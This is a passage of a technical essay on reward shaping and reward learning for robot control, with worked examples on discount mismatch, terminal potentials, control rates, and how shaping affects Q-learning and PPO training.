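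Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward keeps the right optimal policy under all dynamics only if it depends on the state alone. This holds for rewards that take just the state and action as input, but not for those that also take the next state, because they can include shaping.

The state-only form helped considerably in their experiments. They used it to learn a reward from demonstrations of a simulated four-legged robot running, then shrank and disabled the robot's two front legs. A policy retrained on the learned reward crawled with its hind legs and had an average return of 130, compared with 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. A policy trained to imitate the demonstrations on the intact robot scored −59 on the disabled one.

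But a state-only reward can't penalize effort or force, and the restriction can hurt performance even when the environment stays the same. For Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, policies trained with the state-only form scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the state-action form. The state-only form also doesn't protect against poor coverage. The state-only reward that Gleave and colleagues tested in PointMaze produced poor policies even in the original maze.

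### Demonstrations from two environments

Demonstrations under different dynamics can remove the ambiguity without restricting the reward to states. Demonstrations under one set of dynamics cannot distinguish state-action rewards that differ by a shaping term for those dynamics. With demonstrations of the same task under two sets of dynamics, the only differences that remain undetected are shaping terms for both. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition under which these are only constants. It also proves that the reward is not identifiable in some environments with variables that the agent cannot influence. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) concludes that, for state-action rewards in general, transfer to new dynamics requires identifying the reward up to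 a constant.

These results assume that the learner knows the demonstrators' policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add a second environment to their example to show what can go wrong with a finite number of demonstrations. In this environment, the next state is state 0 with a probability of 25%, except that one action in state 0 raises the probability by β. The condition for two demonstrators holds for any β above zero. But when β is small, the negative of the true reward still fits both demonstrators almost perfectly, and a finite sample may not be enough to rule it out. In a third environment, the agent can choose whether to stay in the rewarding state. If it starts in either state with equal probability, the best policy has a return of 9.5, while a policy that optimises the negative reward leaves the rewarding state whenever it can and has a return of 5.

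Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure the angle between the two flat spaces. All such spaces share the constants, so the smallest angle is always zero and the second smallest, θ, is the one that matters. If the learned reward makes each demonstrator's policy optimal to within ε̂, a policy trained on it under any dynamics loses at most

ε̂ / (ησ sin²(θ/2))

where η and σ depend on the environment and on how random the demonstrators are. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times as large. For an engineer, this is a reason to collect demonstrations with clearly different payloads or friction, since two similar settings leave θ small.

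With one demonstrator, the loss stays small if ε̂ is small and the new dynamics are close to the old ones, meaning that the largest angle between the spaces is small. When the success rate on the worn slide drops from 80% to 75%, the sine of this angle is below 0.04, although a general formula in the paper only guarantees that it is below 0.64.

The constants make both guarantees hard to use. With three actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards up to 1, two of the factors in the two-demonstrator bound multiply to about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ for demonstrators with the standard entropy term, which weights randomness and reward equally. The theory also assumes finitely many states and demonstrators who choose every action with positive probability.

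The experiments support the role of the angle. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour learned rewards in a simulated grid from two demonstrators, one in a north wind and one in an east wind, then tested the rewards in a south wind and in still air with the controls shifted. Stronger winds during the demonstrations increased the angle, and the rewards transferred better. Fu and colleagues also ran their tests in simulation. Wu and colleagues used a physical robot but updated the reward on the robot's new runs, so their experiments do not show whether a reward learned under one set of dynamics works unchanged under another.

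### Continuous and nearly deterministic motion

EPIC's finite bound is meant to cover new dynamics, but its coverage constant K can be enormous on a precise robot. Suppose the slide is continuous and one metre long, and the gripper holds its position with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm. Uniform coverage has a density of 0.001 per millimetre, while the density of the gripper's position peaks at about 4 per millimetre, so K is at least about 4,000. For six joints with the same precision and independent errors, K is at least about 4,000⁶, or 4 × 10²¹. If the gripper held its position exactly, K would be infinite.

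Recording coverage from the robot's own runs does not solve this if the dynamics later change. When motion is deterministic, the state and action fix the next state, so all recorded transitions lie on a thin surface in the space of possible transitions. If a simulator's predictions are off by a micrometre everywhere, its surface never meets the robot's. Coverage from the simulator then gives zero probability to every transition the robot makes, and K is infinite even though the simulator is excellent.

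The simulation lemma has the same problem, because it treats two outcomes a micrometre apart as a complete mismatch, so ε is 1. Both results therefore need a version based on distance. For the lemma, let V be the policy's value in the simulator, and suppose that R(s, a, s') + γV(s') changes by at most ℓ for each millimetre that s' moves. If the simulator's next state is always within e millimetres of the real one, the policy's returns in the simulator and on the real robot differ by at most ℓe/(1 − γ). With ℓ = 0.05, e = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.1.

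For EPIC, the Lipschitz bound replaces K with the distance between the coverage distribution and the transitions that the optimal policies make, so a simulator that is off by a micrometre adds very little to the bound. However, this bound needs rewards that change gradually, and many robot tasks reward crossing a threshold. For example, the sparse reward in PointMass jumps from 0 to 1 at a distance of 0.05 from the origin, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant L.

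Replacing the jump with a steep ramp makes the bound valid but too loose to be useful. If the reward rises from 0 to 1 over 0.1 mm, L is at least 10 per millimetre. If the robot's transitions are also 1 mm from the coverage on average, the term L Σ γᵗB(t) in the bound is 10 × 1 × 10 = 100 at γ = 0.9, before multiplication by 16‖R‖₂, although no return can exceed 10.

Contact causes a different problem, because a gripper that closes 1 mm too far to the left may miss the part and leave it on the table instead of lifting it. The real transitions are then far from the simulated ones, so B(t) is large even if the reward is smooth. The value V also drops sharply between a grasp and a miss, which makes ℓ large in the simulation lemma.

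An engineer can find places where the Lipschitz bound is of little use by shifting recorded states by the simulator's typical error and checking whether either reward jumps. To find contact problems, the engineer can apply the same shifts to the starting states in the simulator and look for runs that end very differently. In both cases, the data need to include real transitions from both sides of the boundary, including failed grasps.

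### Latency, hidden forces and camera views

The theory assumes that the policy sees the full state, but part of the guarantee still holds when the policy acts on incomplete sensor readings. Shaping shifts all returns by the same amount, however the robot chose its actions. The upper bounds of EPIC and STARC also limit the loss from switching between two sensor-based policies, if both rewards are functions of the full state. Their proofs use only how often each policy visits each state and action, and any sensor-based policy has the same discounted visit counts as some policy that sees the full state.

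When a robot's policy can use only sensor readings, regret is measured against the best policy with that restriction. STARC still divides this regret by the range of returns for policies with full information. If the returns of sensor-based policies span only a tenth of that range, a normalised regret of 0.1 may mean that the robot lost everything it could have gained. STARC's lower bound no longer holds, because the two policies used to prove a large loss may depend on information the robot doesn't have.

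The guarantee fails when the comparison leaves out part of the state. Suppose the gripper carries out each command one step late. Its state then includes both its position and the waiting command, so there are nine states instead of three. If the engineer records only positions and new commands while the gripper acts at random, the next position appears unrelated to the new command. VAL, with random actions as its fixed policy, then gives a canonical reward of zero for any reward based on positions. The STARC distance between the true reward and the faulty one that favours position 1 falls from 1.61 to 0, and with a finite sample the engineer would be comparing noise.

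The engineer can detect a missing variable by training a model to predict the next state from the current state and command. If adding earlier commands or readings improves the predictions, the recorded state is incomplete. If latency is the cause, the engineer can fix this by including in the state the commands that have been sent but not yet executed.

Hidden contact forces can also make a learned reward wrong even when all its averages over the labelled data are correct. Suppose the gripper must deliver a part to position 2, and a camera shows the part's position but not whether the grip is firm. The grip was firm in 95% of the labelled cases, so the learned reward for resting at position 2 is 0.95. Squeezing the part before setting off takes one extra step, so the learned return is 0.95 × 8.1 = 7.7 with a squeeze and 0.95 × 9 = 8.6 without one. If the part always falls without a squeeze,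 the true returns are 8.1 and 0. The rate of firm grips depends on the policy, unlike the rate of slips on the worn slide. A force sensor would remove the ambiguity only if the reward model used its readings.

A reward model that takes images as input may also depend on the camera's position, which is irrelevant to the task. The engineer can check this without labels by filming the same runs from two positions and computing the distance between the two rewards. A distance clearly above the estimation error shows that the reward depends on the view. A small distance shows only that the two rewards are close, since the same force may be hidden from both views.

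## Checking the discount, the horizon and the control rate

The discount factor γ appears in the return, in the shaping term, in the canonicalisation steps of EPIC, DARD and STARC, and in the regret bounds. The theory assumes that γ is the same in all of them and that runs never end. On a physical robot, the reward and the policy may come from teams that use different discounts, and runs end in a fall or at a time limit. The meaning of γ also depends on how many actions the robot takes per second.

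### A reward shaped at one discount and trained at another

Suppose an engineer shapes a reward at γ and trains a policy on it at γ'. The shaping term then splits into two parts:

γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [γ'Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − γ')Φ(s')

The part in brackets is proper shaping for γ' and does not change the optimal policy. The remaining term, (γ − γ')Φ(s'), is an ordinary reward for entering s'. If γ' is larger than γ, this term penalises entering states with a high potential, which are usually near the goal.

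On the slide, let Φ = (0, 10, 20), γ = 0.9 and γ' = 0.99, so the residue is −0.09Φ(s'). Apart from proper shaping, the gripper is then trained on these rewards:

| Position at the end of the step | True reward | Residue | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.8 | −0.8 |

Staying at position 0 earns 0, while going to position 2 and resting there earns −0.9 − 0.99 × 0.8/(1 − 0.99) = −80.1. The gripper's best policy at position 0 is therefore never to move. This forgoes a true return of 99 (at γ' = 0.99), so the policy's normalised regret is 1.

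The mistake is hard to see in the shaped reward, which is 9 for each of the two moves towards the goal and −1 for every step of rest there. The discounted penalties for resting total only 8.1 at γ = 0.9, but 98 at γ = 0.99.

The size of the potential determines how much harm a discount mismatch does, though it is irrelevant when the discounts match. With the earlier potential of (0, 5, 10), resting at position 2 still earns 0.1 per step once the residue is included, so the gripper goes there. With the larger potential, it goes there only if the training discount is below about 0.949.

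A reward distance reveals the problem only if the engineer computes it at the training discount. The EPIC distance between the true reward and this shaped version is 0 at γ = 0.9 and 0.84 at γ = 0.99. The STARC distance, computed with the policy that always stays, is 0 and 1.33 at the same discounts.

If γ' is smaller than γ, the residue rewards states with a high potential. A common case is a reward equal to the increase in progress, Φ(s') − Φ(s), which is shaping at a discount of 1. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen et al., 2025) presents a model that estimates a robot's progress from camera images, and warns against using the increase in that estimate as the reward. Training at γ' then adds a residue of (1 − γ')Φ(s') at every step, which rewards the robot for staying in a state of high progress. The paper calls this a semantic trap, because the robot may prefer a safe, nearly finished state to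 a risky attempt to finish.

For example, suppose a robot holds a peg above a hole, with progress at 0.9. An attempt to insert it succeeds 40% of the time and earns a completion reward of 1. Otherwise the peg falls out of reach and progress drops to 0. Under the plain increase in progress, an attempt is worth 0.4 × (1 + 0.1) − 0.6 × 0.9 = −0.1 and waiting is worth 0, so the robot waits forever. With shaping at the training discount, and a potential of zero once the run is over, an attempt is worth 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 and waiting forever is worth −0.9, so the robot attempts the insertion. If insertion always succeeded, the robot would finish under either reward.

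### Learning from demonstrations with the wrong discount

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem, because the learner must assume a discount for the demonstrator. Nobody can determine this discount from a person's behaviour, and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* points out that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

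Skalse and Abate began by proving that a learner with a slightly wrong discount isn't guaranteed to recover a reward with the right optimal policies. This holds whenever shaping leaves the demonstrator's behaviour unchanged, as it does for perfect and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, except in trivial environments where actions don't affect the next state. They proved a similar result for a wrong transition function, with redistribution in place of shaping. But this analysis treated two rewards as either equivalent or not, and they presumed that nearly equal discounts would lead to similar policies.

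Their second paper measured the error with a STARC distance scaled from 0 to 1. However close the two discounts are, the learned reward can be up to 0.5 away from the true one, and possibly further, so close discounts don't guarantee a small error.

The triangle inequality explains the figure of 0.5. Let the demonstrator discount at γ, and let F be a shaping term for γ. For any number c, the rewards R + cF and R − cF lead to the same demonstrations, so the learner learns the same reward from both. At any other discount, F is not pure shaping, so as c grows, F dominates both rewards and they become nearly opposite, at a distance close to 1. The learned reward can't be close to both, so it is about 0.5 or more from at least one. If the engineer measures the distance at the demonstrator's own discount, the same argument works with an F shaped at the learner's assumed discount, since R + cF and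 R − cF then fit the data equally well.

A small mismatch can therefore do the same damage if the potential is large enough. On the slide, shaping with a discount of 0.9 and training with 0.901 leaves a residue of −0.001Φ(s'). With Φ = (0, 1000, 2000), a step that ends at position 2 earns 1 − 2 = −1, and the gripper again stays at position 0.

The paper defines the distance between two rewards of length 1 as half their L2 distance. Orthogonal rewards are therefore 0.71 apart, and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60°, which is still a large error. The paper is wrong to equate a distance of 0.5 with nearly orthogonal rewards, and the same correction applies to its remark that almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart.

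The result for a wrong transition function works the same way. Suppose a reward on the worn slide includes −1,000 for a successful move from position 1 and +4,000 for a slip. At a success rate of 80% these average to zero, but at 79% they average 50 per attempt, far more than the true reward.

Both theorems describe the worst case, and their counterexamples need rewards with enormous terms that cancel. A learner biased towards small or simple rewards is unlikely to produce such a reward. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible rewards may remove the counterexamples, but the engineer must then be sure that the true reward is in the set.

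Their example is a reward for a single transition, where they say the discount doesn't affect which policies are optimal. This is true if transitions are deterministic, but the discount can matter if they are stochastic. Suppose a risky route reaches the rewarded transition nine steps sooner than a safe one but works only half the time. The extra nine steps multiply the value of the safe route's reward by 0.39 at γ = 0.9, so the risky route is better. At γ = 0.99 they multiply it by 0.91, so the safe route is better.

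Even with the right discount and dynamics, a small error in the observed policy can produce a large error in the learned reward. The second paper proves this for every behavioural model that varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann-rational one. In the slide example, if the true reward is 0.001 for ending at position 2, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator at position 1 chooses each action with a probability within 0.0004 of one third. The same holds if the reward is −0.001, so telling the two rewards apart takes millions of observations.

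An engineer can test how much the guessed discount matters by fitting the reward at several plausible discounts, then using the training discount to compute the distances between the fitted rewards. If the rewards are far apart, the demonstrations alone don't determine the reward, and labels or preferences are also needed.

### Runs that end

Shaping adds γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) to the return of a run of T steps. In a run that ends, the first term remains and depends on the policy, because the policy affects when and where the run ends.

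Suppose the left end of the slide is open, so that moving left from position 0 drops the gripper and ends the run without reward. At γ = 0.9, falling immediately has a true return of 0, and going to position 2 has a true return of 9. Suppose also that the potential is a neural network that assigns 0 to position 0 and, by accident, 12 to the fallen gripper. Under the shaped reward, falling immediately has a return of 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the best policy is to fall.

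The remedy is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits this rule to Grześ (2017) and notes that it also covers tasks with several terminal states and runs of different lengths. If a run continued forever in its terminal state, shaping would add (γ − 1)Φ(s_T) at every further step. The discounted sum of these terms is −Φ(s_T), which cancels the leftover. Training code stops at the end of the run and never adds these terms, but they are all zero when the terminal potential is zero. A network will not output exact zeros, so the code has to set them.

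*Reward Machines* (2020) describes the requirement as giving all terminal states the same potential. When γ is below 1, that potential must also be zero. For example, if every terminal state has a potential of 10 and γ = 0.9, the terminal potential adds 9 to the return of a run that ends after one step, but only about 3.5 to one that ends after ten, so shaping favours ending early.

The zero rule can produce strange rewards for single steps. If potentials are negative away from the goal, entering any terminal state earns −Φ(s), which is positive even if the terminal state is bad. In an example in *Reward Machines*, an agent gets a reward of 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) calculate that in a grid with lava, an agent halfway to the goal gets about 0.5 from shaping for stepping into the lava and about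 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. Over a whole run, shaping adds the same amount whether the run ends in lava or at the goal, so the best policy still avoids lava. But Khabibullaev and Dandekar predict more deaths early in training, before the agent has learned what it loses later.

Giving a fall a lower potential than a success would break the guarantee, because the difference would count as a real reward. If an engineer wants to penalize falls, the penalty belongs in the true reward.

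Some designers deliberately break the rule that potentials must be zero at terminal states. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) keeps them non-zero because shaping that leaves all returns unchanged gives the agent no lasting incentive to explore. This may change the optimal policy, but the aim is faster learning.

The rule also limits adding a constant to every reward, a change that had looked entirely safe. This is shaping with a constant potential, which isn't zero at the end of a run. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that such a shift can change the optimal policy when runs end. On the open slide, subtracting 2 from every reward makes going to position 2 worth −2 − 0.9 × 10 = −11, while falling at once is worth −2.

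Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the EPIC or STARC distance, so neither metric can reveal this error if the comparison covers only the transitions before the episode ends. The engineer can detect it by adding the fallen gripper as a fourth state, where every action leads back to the same state with a reward of 0. The constant is then added to some transitions but not others, so the distance is positive.

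### A fall and a time limit

A fall ends the task, so the robot can earn no more reward, but a fixed limit on the number of steps usually ends only the recording, and the robot could have carried on. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero when a run reaches this limit, while Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the usual potential there.

Which of them is right depends on how the training algorithm treats the limit. If it counts only the rewards received so far, the leftover γᵀΦ(s_T) biases the return, and the last potential has to be zero. Many algorithms instead bootstrap, which means that they add an estimate of what the robot would have earned after the limit. Under the shaped reward, the correct estimate is V(s_T) − Φ(s_T), where V is the value under the unshaped reward. The two leftover terms then cancel:

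γᵀΦ(s_T) + γᵀ[V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)] = γᵀV(s_T)

With bootstrapping, the final state must therefore keep its potential, because setting it to zero would penalise the robot for being in a high-potential state when the episode reaches its time limit.

If the task has a real deadline, reaching it puts the agent in a terminal state, whose potential is zero. The state then has to include the remaining time, because the same position is worth less when little time is left. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* notes that the potential also depends on time, since it is zero only at the last step.

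The effect of a mistake depends on the length of the run. At γ = 0.99, the factor γᵀ is 0.605 after 50 steps and about 0.00004 after 1,000. Suppose a badly chosen potential is 100 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere, and the training code keeps it at the time limit without bootstrapping. After 50 steps, a gripper that stayed at position 0 still has 60.5 of discounted potential in its return, while one that went to position 2 has earned a true return of only 38.5, so the best policy under the shaped reward is to stay. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the remaining potential is 0.004 and the true return is about 99, so going to position 2 is better. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, the limit was 324 steps, the factor was about 0.04 and no potential was much larger than 1, so the treatment of the potential at the limit hardly mattered. A mistake can matter more when a run ends in a fall, which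 can happen after five steps, when the factor is still 0.95.

An engineer can test the code by computing the shaped and unshaped returns of a few recorded runs, including any bootstrapped estimate. The shaped return minus the unshaped return should be −Φ(s₀) for every run, whether it ended in success, in a fall or at the time limit.

### The control rate

A discount per step has no fixed meaning in seconds. Tan and colleagues derive the conversion from the requirement that an extra delay should always reduce the value of a reward by the same factor, however long the robot has already waited. If D(t) is the weight of a reward t seconds away, this means D(t + s) = D(t)D(s), and the only continuous solutions are D(t) = exp(−λt), where λ is a discount rate per second. For a robot that acts every h seconds, the discount per step is therefore

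γ = exp(−λh)

Engineers often use the factor 1/(1 − γ) from the regret bounds as the effective horizon in steps. At γ = 0.99 this is 100 steps, or 2 seconds for a robot that acts at 50 Hz but only 0.2 seconds at 500 Hz.

Raising the control rate without changing γ therefore changes the task. A reward one second away has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605 at 50 Hz and 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.007 at 500 Hz. Given a choice between a reward of 1 after one second and 0.1 immediately, the robot waits for the larger reward at 50 Hz and takes the smaller one at 500 Hz.

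To keep the horizon at 2 seconds when the control rate rises from 50 to 500 Hz, the engineer has to raise γ from 0.99 to 0.99^(1/10), or about 0.999. This raises the factor 1/(1 − γ) in the EPIC bound about tenfold, from 100 to roughly 1,000. The effect on the guarantee depends on how the reward is scaled. If the robot can still earn up to 1 per step, its possible returns also grow tenfold, so the bound is no larger as a share of them. If the engineer divides the rewards by ten to keep returns the same, the true reward's root mean square also falls tenfold, so the bound on regret doesn't change. Both results assume that the coverage constant K and the distance D stay the same, but either may change because each step now covers a tenth of the motion.

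Per-step rewards need this division whenever the task also has one-off rewards or penalties. Suppose a robot can reach a position that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, but only by taking damage that carries a single penalty of 150. At 50 Hz and γ = 0.99, the position is worth 100, so the robot should avoid it. At 500 Hz and γ = 0.999, it is worth 1,000, so the robot should accept the damage. Reducing the reward to 0.1 per step at 500 Hz brings the value back to 100, and the robot should again avoid the position.

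Shaping adjusts by itself if it uses the new γ. Tan and colleagues show that for a small timestep the shaping term is approximately

γΦ(s') − Φ(s) ≈ h(dΦ/dt − λΦ)

so ten times as many steps each pay about a tenth as much. The discounted sum over a run becomes the integral of the rate of change of exp(−λt)Φ, which again leaves only the two ends. They conclude that their reward is robust to changes in control frequency. The approximation isn't needed for the guarantee, because the sum telescopes exactly at any timestep, but it shows that the strength of the guidance per second stays about the same.

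This robustness disappears if the old shaping is already built into the reward. A reward model trained on shaped labels at 50 Hz and γ = 0.99 keeps the old shaping term when reused at 500 Hz and γ = 0.999, which leaves an error of −0.009Φ(s') per step. If the agent stays in one state forever, the discounted errors add up to −9Φ, the same total as for the mismatch between 0.9 and 0.99 on the slide. It is safer to store the unshaped reward and the potential separately and combine them using the current discount.

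The control rate also affects how much the potential at the end of a run contributes to the return. Tan and colleagues' proof allows infinite runs, but their robots learned from about 150 attempts in about an hour, or roughly 24 seconds per attempt. If γ is 0.99, the factor γᵀ that multiplies the final potential after 24 seconds is about 0.000006 at 50 Hz and 0.30 at 5 Hz. A slow controller therefore needs correct terminal potentials even for attempts this long.

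### Tasks judged without a discount

Many robot tasks have no natural discount. The customer cares about the success rate or the total number of parts moved in a shift, and the engineer discounts only because training works better with a discount. Bahrpeyma describes shaping as training on one reward and evaluating on another. In these tasks, the discount also differs between training and evaluation.

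Setting γ = 1 would remove the difference, but most of the theory would no longer apply. The return of an endless run can be infinite, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) in the bounds has no finite value. Shaping remains safe if every run ends in a terminal state with a potential of zero, because the added terms still sum to −Φ(s₀). If a time limit ends the run instead, the sum also includes Φ(s_T), which is not discounted however long the run was. EPIC's canonicalisation also adds a constant to every step, which can change the ranking of policies when runs differ in length.

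A related mistake is to judge progress by the undiscounted sum of the shaped reward, which many training logs display. This sum applies a discount of 1 to a reward shaped at γ, so it brings back the residue. Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that for negative potentials the sum grows with the length of the run. In their grid, the potential is −1 at the start and 0 at the goal, and γ is 0.99. An agent that stands still until the limit of 324 steps collects 3.24 from shaping and nothing from the task. One that reaches the goal in 20 steps collects about 1.1 from shaping and 0.94 from the task, for a total of about 2.04. Standing still therefore has the higher undiscounted sum, although its discounted shaped return is only 0.96, compared with 1.78 for reaching the goal. Logging the unshaped reward avoids this problem.

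A policy that maximizes discounted return can still have a poor success rate. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for completing a task and can use either a fast method that takes 5 steps and works 80% of the time or a careful method that takes 50 steps and always works. At γ = 0.99, the fast method has a discounted value of 0.8 × 0.99⁴ = 0.77 and the careful one 0.99⁴⁹ = 0.61. The optimal policy therefore uses the fast method, which has zero discounted regret but fails in a fifth of attempts. The careful method is better only when γ exceeds about 0.995.

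For tasks of this kind, an engineer can convert a bound on discounted regret into one on the success rate. Let p be the best possible success rate, and suppose some policy achieves it and never needs more than T steps to succeed. That policy's discounted return is at least γᵀ⁻¹p. If the trained policy has a discounted regret of at most B, its own return is at least γᵀ⁻¹p − B. Its success rate can't be lower than its return, since discounting only makes successes count for less. Hence

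success rate ≥ γᵀ⁻¹p − B

With T = 50, p = 1 and B = 0.05, this guarantees a success rate of 56% at γ = 0.99 and 90% at γ = 0.999. Raising γ makes the first term larger, but it also makes a small B harder to prove, because 1/(1 − γ) rises tenfold while the reward, which is now given only once, does not grow with the horizon. For the same K and reward size, the learned reward has to be ten times as close to the true one to give the same B.

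## Shaping the reward while a robot is trained

The regret bounds assume that training finds a policy that scores highly under the learned reward, but it may not if the reward is sparse. A gripper that picks its actions at random takes 9 steps on average to reach position 2 from position 0. On a slide with a hundred positions, it would take an average of 14,850 steps to reach the far end, and every action would earn the same reward until then. With potential-based shaping, the reward can depend on whether the gripper moved in the right direction, starting with its first move.

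Shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, including those that a neural network can represent. But it does not guarantee that training will find the best policy, or find it quickly. The same algorithm may learn quickly from one reward and never learn from an equivalent one.

### Shaping as a first guess

Q-learning, a standard training method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards R + γ max Q(s', a'), where the maximum is over the next actions a'. Müller and Kudenko start from Eric Wiewiora's 2003 proof that shaping a Q-learner's reward with Φ has the same effect as keeping the original reward and adding Φ(s) to every starting estimate Q(s, a).

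To see why, suppose the learner with the shaped reward has the estimates Q. The gap between its target and its current estimate is

R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)

Regrouping the terms gives

R + γ max [Q(s', a') + Φ(s')] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

A learner with the shaped reward and the estimates Q has the same gap between its target and its current estimate as a learner with the original reward and the estimates Q + Φ. Both learners therefore make the same correction, and their estimates continue to differ by Φ(s). That difference is the same for every action in a state, so both learners prefer the same actions.

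For example, suppose the gripper's potential is Φ = (0, 5, 10) and both learners move their estimates halfway to the target at each update. When the gripper first moves right from position 1, the learner with the shaped reward gets 5 and raises its estimate from 0 to 2.5. The other learner's estimate starts at 5 and its target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so it raises its estimate to 7.5, and the two estimates still differ by 5.

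A potential is thus a first guess at the value of each state, and the best guess is the optimal value. With Φ = (9, 10, 10), the shaped reward is 0 for every optimal action on the slide and between −1.9 and −0.9 for every other action. The gripper can then learn whether an action is good or bad by trying it once.

Even this perfect potential can fail if the starting estimates are wrong. Müller and Kudenko tested it on a 25 × 25 grid. With starting estimates of −1 or 1, the agent had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. With 0 it learned quickly but took longer to become reliable, and a start very close to 0 solved that problem. (The paper gives this last value as 0.01, but its argument requires a slightly negative number.)

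### Adding a constant to the potential

Suppose all estimates start at Q₀. The first time the learner tries an action with shaped reward R', the target is R' + γQ₀, so the estimate rises only if

R' > (1 − γ)Q₀

Most Q-learners usually choose the action with the highest estimated value, so the learner repeats an action if its estimate rises and tries another if it falls. When the initial estimates Q₀ are 0, the sign of the shaped reward therefore determines what the learner does next.

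Adding a constant to the potential can change the sign of the shaping reward for standing still. In a task without other step rewards, standing still earns (γ − 1)Φ(s) per step. With γ = 0.99 and Φ(s) = 10, this is −0.1, so the robot soon tries another action. With Φ(s) = −10, it is 0.1, and the robot may keep standing still.

On the slide, subtracting 10 from the potential gives Φ = (−10, −5, 0) and adds 1 to every shaped reward. The best policy stays the same, but staying at position 0 now earns 1. If the gripper tries staying first, its estimate for that action climbs towards 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 while the estimates for untried actions remain at 0, so only random exploration can get it moving. If we instead add 10 to the original potential, staying earns −1 and the gripper tries another action at once.

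Müller and Kudenko propose choosing the constant to match the task. If most steps earn r and the learner's value estimates start at Q₀, they add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every non-terminal state, with b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r. This adds b to each shaped reward, so the direction of the learner's first update depends only on whether the potential has risen or fallen. In their grid experiments with a single reward at the goal, the agent learned the task within 250,000 steps only when b matched the starting estimates.

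A large constant causes a problem at the end of a run, where the potential has to be zero. If every step has a penalty of 1 and Q₀ = 0, then b = 1, which lowers the potential by 20 at γ = 0.95. Ending a run then gives a shaping reward of about 20, wherever it ends. The grid had such a penalty, and with the matching constant the agent sometimes learned quickly. At other times it kept returning to places where the time limit had cut off an earlier run, because Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero there.

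The pattern was similar with neural networks, whose starting estimates an engineer can't set exactly. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill and each step costs 1, only b = 0 and b = 1 worked reliably, and b = 1 worked best. In Cart Pole, where a cart balances a pole and each step earns 1, values of b up to 0 sped up learning, but positive values ruined it.

Another problem is that a robot can receive a negative shaping reward for a small improvement. If Φ is positive, a step that raises it by δ gives a shaping reward of γ(Φ + δ) − Φ, which is positive only if δ > (1 − γ)Φ/γ. At γ = 0.99 and Φ = 10, the reward is negative for any improvement below about 0.1. Müller and Kudenko reduce this problem with a potential that grows exponentially with progress. With their base of 32 and γ = 0.99, a step that completes at least 0.3% of the task gives a positive shaping reward,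 regardless of how much the robot has already completed.

### Early deaths and endless loops

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how shaping affects training in two small navigation tasks. An agent must cross a 9 × 9 grid through a single gap in either a wall or a strip of lava, and stepping into the lava ends the run. The agent sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 area around it and has no memory. It learns through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that improves a policy in small steps.

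Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials, both −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. One uses the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other uses the length of the shortest path around obstacles. Each condition had ten runs of 3 million steps, and they registered their main comparisons in advance. The table shows the success rate averaged over training and the share of training runs that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps.

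| Measure, task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Success, lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Success, wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Success, wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Early deaths, lava, 7 × 7 | 23% | 53% | 29% |
| Early deaths, lava, 5 × 5 | 19% | 58% | 43% |

The shortest-path potential helped in the lava task because it leads the agent to the gap, and finding the gap was the unshaped agent's main problem. The straight-line potential points across the lava and did not help. In the wall task with the larger view, the agent already learned well without shaping.

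The early deaths agree with the prediction that setting the potential to zero at terminal states would cause more of them. This can't be the whole explanation, since both potentials are zero there but the straight-line potential led to many more deaths. The straight-line potential also rewards steps towards the lava, which probably accounts for much of the difference. For a physical robot, these deaths would mean real damage during training, which the regret of the final policy does not include.

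In the wall task with the smaller view, three of the ten runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while every unshaped run did. The failed agents looped until the time limit. Timing out gave more undiscounted reward (2.5 to 2.8) than reaching the goal (2.1), because a negative potential adds a small bonus at each step. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested whether this bonus caused the failures by adding 1 to the potential, which turns the bonus into a penalty. Two of ten runs still failed, so the bonus alone does not explain the loops.

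Another possible cause is the critic, the part of PPO that estimates the value of the current state. Under the shaped reward, the critic has to learn V − Φ, where V is the original value. Once it has learned this exactly, the shaping cancels out of PPO's training signal, by the same algebra as in Wiewiora's result, so shaping affects the policy only while the critic is wrong. With a small view, the critic may never learn V − Φ well, because Φ depends on the agent's position in the whole grid, which the agent can't see. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did not test this explanation.

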